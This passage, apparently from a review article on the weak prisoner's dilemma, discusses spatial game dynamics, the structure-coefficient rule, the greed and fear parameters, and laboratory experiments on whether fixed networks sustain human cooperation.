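Hauert also places two standard sets of payoffs on the map, Axelrod's 5, 3, 1, 0 and the milder 4, 3, 1, 0. He concludes that both lead to universal defection because a 3 × 3 block of cooperators is neither stable nor able to grow. The block cannot grow, but with eight neighbours and the copy-the-best rule, an isolated block survives in both games. Its centre scores 8 in rescaled payoffs, whatever S is, while the best-placed defector scores 6 in the first game and 4.5 in the second. Hauert also notes that such blocks are quite likely to form when T is below 2 and most players cooperate at the start. The milder game meets the condition on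 T, since its rescaled T is 1.5.

Schweitzer and colleagues draw a finer map using only the players' scores. They fix R = 3 and S = 0, give each player four neighbours, and draw lines on a plane with P from 0 to 3 and T from 3 to 6. The weak game is the edge where P = 0. The snowdrift game is not on the map because it needs P below S. The lines 3T + P = 12 and 2T + 2P = 9 enclose the chaotic range, which narrows as P rises and ends at P = 0.75 and T = 3.75. Axelrod's payoffs are on another line, 2T + 2P = 12. On this line, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours ties with a defector with two cooperating neighbours, so the outcome for this textbook example depends on how the model breaks ties.

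In 2026, *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* studied games with P above and below S, for players with four neighbours. It used 50 × 50 grids, with 20%, 50% or 80% cooperators at the start, and measured whether a small difference between two copies of a grid grew or disappeared. It then derived eight lines, none of them P = S, at which a cooperator and a defector in some typical local arrangement score the same.

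Three of these lines bound lasting chaos at all three starting shares. On the prisoner's dilemma side, only two matter, and they are the same as Schweitzer and colleagues' lines after rescaling. Lasting chaos there requires

1/3 < Dg < (1 − Dr)/2.

The region is a triangle whose base is the weak game with b from 4/3 to 3/2. Its tip is the donation game with Dg = Dr = 1/3, where the benefit is four times the cost. At Dr = 0.2, Dg can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.4. With four neighbours, the chaotic patterns therefore extend well into the strict dilemma, and they also continue on the snowdrift side.

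The kind of chaos can depend on the initial share of cooperators. If a fifth of the players cooperate at the start, the whole chaotic range of the weak game is in a region where very small disturbances shrink but larger ones keep the grid changing indefinitely. That region extends to both sides of P = S. Simulations on grids up to 200 cells wide, run for up to 100,000 rounds, indicate that small grids or short runs do not cause the effect.

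The transition to extinction under random updating also occurs when P is above S. *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications* (2009) lowered S below 0 in two lattice models with a random element controlled by a parameter p. At S = −0.01, the map of outcomes was almost the same as at S = 0. At S = −0.5, the two strategies coexisted over a smaller area of the map, and the critical value of p at b = 1.05 was about half its value at S = −0.01. The transition belonged to the directed percolation class at both values of S.

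### Why space can hurt cooperation in the snowdrift game

If S is above P, a well-mixed population keeps some cooperators, so a grid helps cooperation only if it keeps a larger share. With R = 1, P = 0 and T = 1.5, the well-mixed share is 17% at S = 0.1 and 50% at S = 0.5. When P = S, and throughout the strict dilemma, that share is zero, so any cooperators surviving on a grid show that it helps.

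Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. Hauert's earlier map showed this for four neighbours. With eight neighbours, the grid tended to increase cooperation when T was between 1 and 2 and reduce it above 2, although the result below 2 depended heavily on the starting share of cooperators and the copying rule.

Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, found a similar contrast in groups. Each cooperator gives up some payoff to produce a benefit that the whole group shares. If each added contribution is worth less than the last, a lone cooperator may gain by contributing while a member of a cooperative group gains by stopping, as in a snowdrift game. Space helped cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma versions, but only over a limited range, and often hurt them in the snowdrift versions.

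Despite this contrast, the dynamics need not jump at P = S. For example, a grid might have 10% cooperators at both S = 0 and S = 0.1, which would be more than in a well-mixed population at S = 0 but fewer than in one at S = 0.1.

The rule players use to update their strategies also matters. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, compared networks and update rules across the whole range of two-player games. They rejected the common view that spatial structure has much the same effect under any update rule. In a 2009 review, *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, they concluded that population structure has no general effect on cooperation. They attributed apparent contradictions between studies of the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game partly to the studies' different update rules.

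The review also describes an extreme case in which P has no influence. In this case, the population is well mixed, only one pair plays before a player reproduces, and the chance of reproducing is proportional to the payoff. If the two players use the same strategy, that strategy reproduces whatever they earn. The payoffs matter only when a cooperator meets a defector, so the outcome depends on T and S alone. With S = 0, the defector in such a pair always reproduces, so b makes no difference either.

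### A rule that depends only on the sum of greed and fear

One mathematical result favours the single parameter. In 2009, Corina Tarnita and co-authors proved that, under weak selection, cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run if

σR + S > T + σP.

*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) sets each player's fitness to 1 plus a small multiple of its payoff, so the game only slightly affects who reproduces. Mutations keep reintroducing both strategies. The structure coefficient σ can depend on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the four payoffs. It measures how much more weight meetings between players of the same type carry than meetings between different types. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1.

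After rescaling, the rule becomes

Dg + Dr < σ − 1.

The condition depends only on the sum of greed (Dg) and fear (Dr). In the weak game, Dr is 0 and the condition is b < σ. A strict prisoner's dilemma meets the condition exactly when the weak game with b = 1 + Dg + Dr does. For Axelrod's payoffs, this b is 2.5, which is outside the usual range of 1 to 2.

For large networks where everyone has k neighbours, Nowak and colleagues give σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) under death–birth updating. In this process, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. The condition is then

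Dg + Dr < 2/(k − 1).

With k = 4, the sum of greed and fear must be below 2/3. This means b must be below 5/3 in the weak game, which has no fear, while greed must be below 1/3 in a donation game, where fear equals greed. In terms of benefit β and cost c, the donation game's condition is β > kc.

The limit of 5/3 also follows from the edge condition for eight neighbours, 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P, which becomes the σ rule with σ = 5/3 when divided by 3. The form matches because a cooperator on the border has five neighbours of its own type and three of the other, and so does the defector opposite. The match in value is a coincidence, since the death–birth rule with eight neighbours has σ = 9/7.

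The rule tells us which strategy is in the majority, but not how large the majority is. For that, Ito and Tanimoto use a version of the replicator equation for networks, which adds an amount H to S and subtracts it from T. With rescaled payoffs and four neighbours,

H = (4 − Dg − Dr)/10.

The network thus reduces greed and fear by the same amount, H. In the weak game with b = 1.5, H is 0.35, so greed falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and fear from 0 to −0.35. The game now behaves like a snowdrift game, with 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 70% cooperators. The next table gives the share of cooperators, calculated this way, for weak and donation games with the same total of greed and fear.

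| Dg + Dr | b in the weak game | Cooperators in the weak game | Cooperators in the donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 0% |

In both games the majority switches at 2/3, as the rule requires. But the donation game jumps from full cooperation to full defection, while the weak game passes through a mixture of the two. The weak game can therefore predict the majority correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of the amount of cooperation.

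By the same formula, with greed held at 0.5, the share of cooperators falls as P rises above S, from 70% at Dr = 0 to 60% at 0.1, 43% at 0.2 and 10% at 0.3, and reaches zero at about 0.32. On the snowdrift side, where S is above P, the share is 77% at S = 0.1, compared with 17% in a well-mixed population. Under this update rule, population structure helps cooperators whether P is above or below S.

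Hauert's 2006 paper suggests why death–birth updating favours cooperators. When a cooperator competes with a neighbouring defector, it has just raised its rival's score. Under death–birth updating, the two compete for an empty site between them and are usually not neighbours, so the cooperator has not helped its rival. The Fermi rule compares direct neighbours, and on the square lattice without self-play its extinction threshold falls to b = 1 as noise grows, the value σ = 1 would give.

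### Where the rule stops working

The rule's first limit is that it assumes weak selection. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that results for weak selection do not generally carry over to stronger selection in finite populations. Nowak and May's players always copy the highest scorer, so the rule does not apply to them, even though one of their thresholds is also 5/3.

The formula for σ also assumes a large population. Richter (2019), in *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games*, gives a version for a single cooperator among N players:

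σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N].

With four neighbours per player, the limit on b is 1.61 for 100 players and 1.22 for 12. The starting arrangement matters too. Richter examined several networks of 12 players and found one, with three neighbours per player, where a particular placement of five cooperators raised σ to 1.92, compared with 1.5 for a single cooperator.

Networks with hubs can give very different results. Nowak and colleagues report σ = 1 under death–birth updating for a star of three or more players, where one central player is linked to all the others. With σ = 1, the weak game never favours cooperators when b is above 1. Santos and Pacheco found high cooperation on networks with hubs for b up to 2, but their players copied successful neighbours under much stronger selection.

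If mutations are rare, the rule compares the probability that a single cooperator eventually takes over a population of defectors with the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) notes that the first can exceed the second without exceeding 1/N, a mutant's chance of taking over if payoffs didn't matter. If R + P = S + T, satisfying the rule guarantees that the first probability also exceeds 1/N. Donation games satisfy this equation, but the weak game satisfies it only at b = 1.

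A single σ is also not enough when payoffs depend on who is playing as well as on their strategies. McAvoy and Wakeley (2020), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, give the example of a cooperator who produces a fixed benefit and divides it among its neighbours. A neighbour of a well-connected cooperator then receives less than a neighbour of a poorly connected one. They derive separate coefficients for each pair of positions in the network. They also find that whether selection favours a trait can depend on the mutation rate.

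### One measure of the dilemma or two

Reporting greed and fear separately is useful because different routes to cooperation affect them differently. Suppose, for example, that players meet repeatedly, with probability w of another round after each one, and that cooperators defect for the rest of the encounter once someone has exploited them. With Ito and Tanimoto's payoff matrix, greed becomes (1 − w)(1 + Dg) − 1 and fear becomes (1 − w)Dr.

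With w = 0.5, the weak game with b = 1.5 has greed of −0.25 and no fear, so cooperators spread from any starting share above zero. A donation game that starts with greed and fear of 0.5 each ends up with greed of −0.25 but fear of 0.25, which makes it a stag hunt. Cooperators then spread only if they already make up more than half the population. The weak game leaves out this obstacle because it has no fear for repetition to overcome.

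When players are related and each values the other's payoff at a fraction r of its own, Ito and Tanimoto replace S with (S + rT)/(1 + r) and T with (T + rS)/(1 + r). At r = 0.2, the weak game with b = 1.5 becomes a snowdrift game in which half the players cooperate. The donation game with the same greed remains a prisoner's dilemma, with greed and fear both reduced to 0.17. Someone who studied only the weak game would conclude that even slight relatedness lets cooperators survive.

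Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) both have to be measured relative to R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Suppose two donation games both have T − R = P − S = 0.5, but R − P is 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Defectors win both games in a well-mixed population. On a large network with four neighbours per player and death–birth updating, defectors win only the first game, because the scaled greed and fear add up to 1 in the first game and 1/3 in the second.

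Wang, Kokubo and colleagues proposed the scaled measures for this reason in *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games* (2015). They proved that, in an infinite well-mixed population with any of five standard mechanisms for cooperation, the conditions for evolutionary stability and the equilibrium shares depend only on scaled greed and fear. They found a similar result for takeover probabilities in finite populations. The measures also worked well in simulations on spatial networks, except when players had very unequal numbers of neighbours.

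Commenting on that work in *Re-parametrizing the dilemmas*, Mobilia (2015) agrees that the new measures are a natural and efficient choice, especially for finite populations. He asks whether they can be extended to asymmetric games and games with more strategies, and whether they would give simple conditions for evolutionary stability under strong selection.

In some cases, one measure largely determines the outcome. *Evolving cognitive environment drives critical transitions in voluntary vaccination dynamics* models people deciding whether to get vaccinated. Outcomes for the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game are very similar, so changing the sign of Dr matters little. Greed has the larger effect because 40% to 60% of people avoid infection without a vaccine, while only 5% to 15% catch the disease despite having one. The payoffs linked to greed therefore count four to ten times as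 much.

In the findings that Weng and Lee cite, by contrast, fear is the stronger influence. Which measure matters more therefore depends on how often players face each situation. *Spatial reciprocity for discrete, continuous and mixed strategy setups* also reports that patterns of cooperation on networks differ between games on the border of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, where the weak game is, and games on the border of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Varying b explores only the first border.

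## What people do when they play this matrix

When people play the weak prisoner's dilemma on a fixed network, more than half of them cooperate at first, but only 20% to 30% still do after a few dozen rounds. They cooperate about as little when experimenters give them new neighbours every round. The players choose freely, so these experiments also test the copying rules that the thresholds for b depend on.

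### Two experiments with b = 10/7

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, followed Nowak and May's setup as closely as they could. They placed 169 engineering students from a Madrid university on a virtual 13 × 13 grid with wrapped edges and eight neighbours each. In every round, each student picked one of two colours and played it against all eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector earned nothing, so P and S are both 0. Dividing the payoffs by 7 gives b = 10/7, or about 1.43.

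Gallotti and Grujić (2019), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, explain that the weak game was meant to produce more cooperation than a strict one. Grujić and colleagues add that defection is not "risk dominant" with these payoffs. That claim is doubtful on the usual test, which assumes the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, because defecting then earns 5 cents on average and cooperating earns 3.5.

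The second experiment, in *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs in an experimental currency. In December 2011, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues in Zaragoza had 1,229 students from 42 high schools play at the same time. They put 625 on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

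In both experiments, the same people played first with fixed neighbours and then with neighbours who changed every round. The Madrid students then played a third part with fixed neighbours in new positions.

| Part | Neighbours | Rounds | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, fixed | 8 | 47 | above 50% | about 20% |
| Madrid, reshuffled | 8 | 60 | about 20% | about 20% |
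| Madrid, fixed again | 8 | 58 | 32% | about 20% |
| Zaragoza grid, fixed | 4 | 51 | about 60% | about 30% |
| Zaragoza unequal network, fixed | 2 to 16 | 51 | about 60% | about 30% |
| Zaragoza, both networks reshuffled | as before | 59 | about 30% | slow decline |

The two Zaragoza networks gave almost identical curves, so it made no visible difference whether players had equal numbers of neighbours. The comparison with reshuffled neighbours is weaker evidence, because by then the players had already seen cooperation fail. The third part of the Madrid experiment helps here, because fixed neighbours brought cooperation back up to 32%, although it soon fell again.

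Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues write that simulations predicted a high level of cooperation for these payoffs. This is true if players have eight neighbours and copy the highest scorer, because b = 10/7 is then in a range where about 88% cooperate on a large grid. With four neighbours, cooperators are a minority at the same b, which is in the chaotic range, and they die out under the Fermi rule with K = 0.4. Grujić and colleagues reran Nowak and May's rule on their own 13 × 13 grid and got either no cooperation or almost full cooperation, depending on the starting arrangement, but never the level they had seen in the students.

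The unequal network was also not a full test of the predictions for scale-free networks, which depend on players seeing that hubs earn more than their neighbours. The students' screens showed each neighbour's earnings divided by that neighbour's number of links and multiplied by the viewer's own number of links. A hub with 16 cooperating neighbours therefore appeared to earn no more than a cooperator with two. In simulations that use average payoffs, cooperators nearly die out on scale-free networks at this b.

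### Whether people copy the best-paid neighbour

In the Madrid experiment, more than 70% of choices matched what the best-paid player in the neighbourhood had just done. But with only two actions available, many choices will match by chance. To find out how many, Grujić and colleagues kept each student's sequence of moves and shuffled the students' positions on the grid a thousand times. Choices matched about as often on the shuffled grids as on the real one. In the questionnaires, no student reported copying the best neighbour.

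The students' choices depended instead on how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round and on whether they had cooperated themselves. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern and fitted straight lines to it. The table gives the chance of cooperating at the two ends of those lines.

| Network and player's last move | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
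|---|---|---|
| Grid, cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Grid, defected | 35% | 20% |
| Unequal network, cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Unequal network, defected | 31% | 28% |

People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when others had cooperated too. This was not true of people who had just defected. On the grid, they became less likely to cooperate when others had, as if they saw a chance to exploit them.

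A rule like this leaves little for the network to do. Suppose a share c of the players cooperate and everyone faces roughly the same mix of neighbours. On the grid, the share stays constant when

c = c(0.457 + 0.122c) + (1 − c)(0.350 − 0.149c),

which gives c = 37%. The lines for the unequal network give 39%. Neither the number of neighbours nor their arrangement appears in the equation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this from the behaviour of people in earlier experiments: with a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, networks of very different kinds should all give the same level as a well-mixed population.

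The equation doesn't contain b either. The four fitted numbers presumably depend on b, but both experiments used b = 10/7, so they can't show how. They give only one point on the curve of cooperation against b, and no extinction threshold.

Some of the moodiness in Zaragoza may be an artefact. When a player took longer than 20 seconds, the computer moved for them, repeating their last action 90% of the time. It made about a tenth of all moves. If the fits include those moves, they add about 8 percentage points to the gap in cooperation between players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. In Madrid, the computer made at most four of the 169 choices in over 90% of rounds, so it can't explain the pattern there.

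The students also differed a lot. In the first part of the Madrid experiment, Grujić and colleagues classified 125 of them as conditional cooperators, 41 as always or mostly defecting, and three as always or mostly cooperating. By the third part, the numbers were 91, 69 and nine. A simulation in which everybody followed the same average rule roughly matched the overall level of cooperation, but its players' earnings were far more similar than the students' were.

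Reciprocity seems to be part of the explanation. When neighbours changed every round, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated became *less* likely to do so again as more of their neighbours cooperated. There is little point in rewarding or punishing neighbours who have already been replaced.

The reason cooperation declines is less clear. In Zaragoza, the number of students who hardly ever cooperated kept growing, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspect that disappointed conditional cooperators gave up. But the Madrid students reacted to their neighbours in much the same way in the first 20 rounds of a part as in the last 20. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) offers another account of the Zaragoza data, in which players weigh their own gain against conforming to a norm.

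### When people can see what others earn

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, found a larger role for imitation, although in a different game. They paid players 40 cents for exploiting a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 10 for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. This is the strict prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, in which greed and fear are both 0.5.

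The players were 400 biology students in groups of 16, each group on a 4 × 4 grid with four neighbours per player. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for all 25 rounds, and ten had them reshuffled. Each group played under only one condition, so experience with the other could not distort the comparison, as it could in Spain. Cooperation started at 70% with fixed neighbours and 71% with reshuffled ones, and fell in both conditions, with no significant difference between them.

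Copying the best-paid neighbour explained 62% of choices at the start, and the unexplained share shrank by about 4% a round. Players were more likely to switch the more a neighbour with the other strategy out-earned them, as under the Fermi rule, but they also often switched for no visible reason. When all four neighbours were using the same strategy as the player, cooperators still switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%. Simulations with that much random choice gave almost the same result whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled, because clusters of cooperators broke up before they could protect their members. In simulations of Nowak and May's game at b = 1.85, making 5% of choices at random is enough to destroy most cooperation.

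Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, went back to the same 400 players. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, described that study's evidence for imitation as only borderline significant and designed a more direct test. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 grids. Five groups saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and the other four saw only the actions.

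Cooperation fell from 50% to between 30% and 40% in both conditions, but players who could see earnings reacted more strongly to them. In the paper's fitted model, a payoff gap of 10 points raised the odds of switching by about 90% when earnings were visible and 30% when they were not. Most of this imitation reduced cooperation, since defectors usually earned more. The analysis treats every decision as a separate data point, although the decisions came from only nine groups, so the very small p-values overstate how certain the effect is. Grujić and Lenaerts also acknowledge that seeing a richer neighbour may simply have provoked an emotional response.

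People probably don't ignore payoffs entirely, but they follow them much less strictly than Nowak and May's players do. Nowak and May's rule produces clusters only when players follow it strictly.

### A fixed network that kept people cooperating

Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014) that most earlier experiments had used payoffs for which theory predicted that cooperation would fail. They arranged people in a ring and linked each person to the nearest one, two or three players on either side. The players played donation games in which a cooperator paid 10 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 units. The researchers expected cooperation to last only if β/c, the ratio of benefit to cost per neighbour, was greater than k, the number of neighbours, as the σ rule requires for donation games on large networks.

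In the laboratory, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with β/c = 6 and two neighbours. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the experimenters reshuffled them. Rand and colleagues then recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games, using every combination of β/c and number of neighbours k from 2, 4 and 6. Cooperation in the three combinations with β/c above k, taken together, stabilised in the second half, while it kept falling in the other six. It also fell in reshuffled versions of those three games, so a high benefit alone was not enough to sustain it.

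Cooperators formed lasting clusters when β/c was above k. In those games, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators, and people surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in games where β/c was not above k.

For games that are not donation games, Rand and colleagues replace β/c with

Q* = (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S).

In the weak game this is (b + 1)/(b − 1), or 5.67 at b = 10/7. The Zaragoza grid, where each player has four neighbours, meets the condition, but the Madrid experiment, with eight, does not.

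| Experiment | Greed | Fear | Q* | Neighbours | Did cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | no |
| Madrid | 0.43 | 0 | 5.67 | 8 | no |
| Zaragoza grid | 0.43 | 0 | 5.67 | 4 | no |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 4 | no |
| Rand and colleagues, β/c = 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Rand and colleagues, β/c = 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 | 2 or 4 | yes |

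In two experiments in the table, cooperation fell even though the game met the condition. Rand and colleagues discount the Zaragoza result because each network was run only once, and because high-school students may experiment more than older players. The fitted lines give some support to the second reason. On the Zaragoza grid, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators defected in the next round about 42% of the time, eight times the rate in Rand and colleagues' successful games. The gap is large, although the 42% figure comes from the end of a fitted line and may include moves by the computer.

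The same point may explain Grujić and Lenaerts' result, which they take as a reason to revise the condition. Rand and colleagues calculate that when players switch at random 5.1% of the time, β/c has to exceed 4.99 with four neighbours. In Grujić and Lenaerts' game β/c was exactly 5, so if players switched at random any more often than that, the theory would no longer predict success.

### Whether the form of the payoffs matters

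Cooperation also fell in two of the donation games in the table, so the difference between weak and donation payoffs doesn't explain these results by itself, though it could have contributed. The closest pair in the table is the Zaragoza grid, which used the weak game, and Rand and colleagues' donation game with β/c = 6 and four neighbours. Their values of Q* are nearly the same, but the weak game has more than twice the greed and no fear. If people care more about what they can gain from a cooperator than about what a defector can cost them, cooperation would be harder to sustain in the weak game. The two experiments also differ in the shape of the network, the age of the players, the number of rounds and the way the choice was described, so comparing them can't show whether the payoffs made a difference.

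Comparing weak and strict games on grids suggests the opposite. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) compares the weak games played on grids in Madrid and Zaragoza with Traulsen and colleagues' strict game. Cooperation ended at between 15% and 35% in the three experiments and was lowest in the strict game. A few people in each weak game cooperated in more than 65% of rounds, but nobody did in the strict game. One would expect this if fear matters, since the weak game has none.

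But greed was also higher in the strict game, at 0.5 compared with 0.43. The strict game had much smaller grids, and its instructions described the choices as cooperative or not, while the Spanish students saw only colours. The friendlier wording may be why cooperation started highest in the strict game. To isolate the effect of the tie between P and S, an experiment would have to keep the grid, the instructions and the other three payoffs the same, and pay some groups a cent or two for mutual defection. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, varied the payoffs systematically across eight games with the same players. However, those games were played in pairs, with one person moving after the other, and not on a network.
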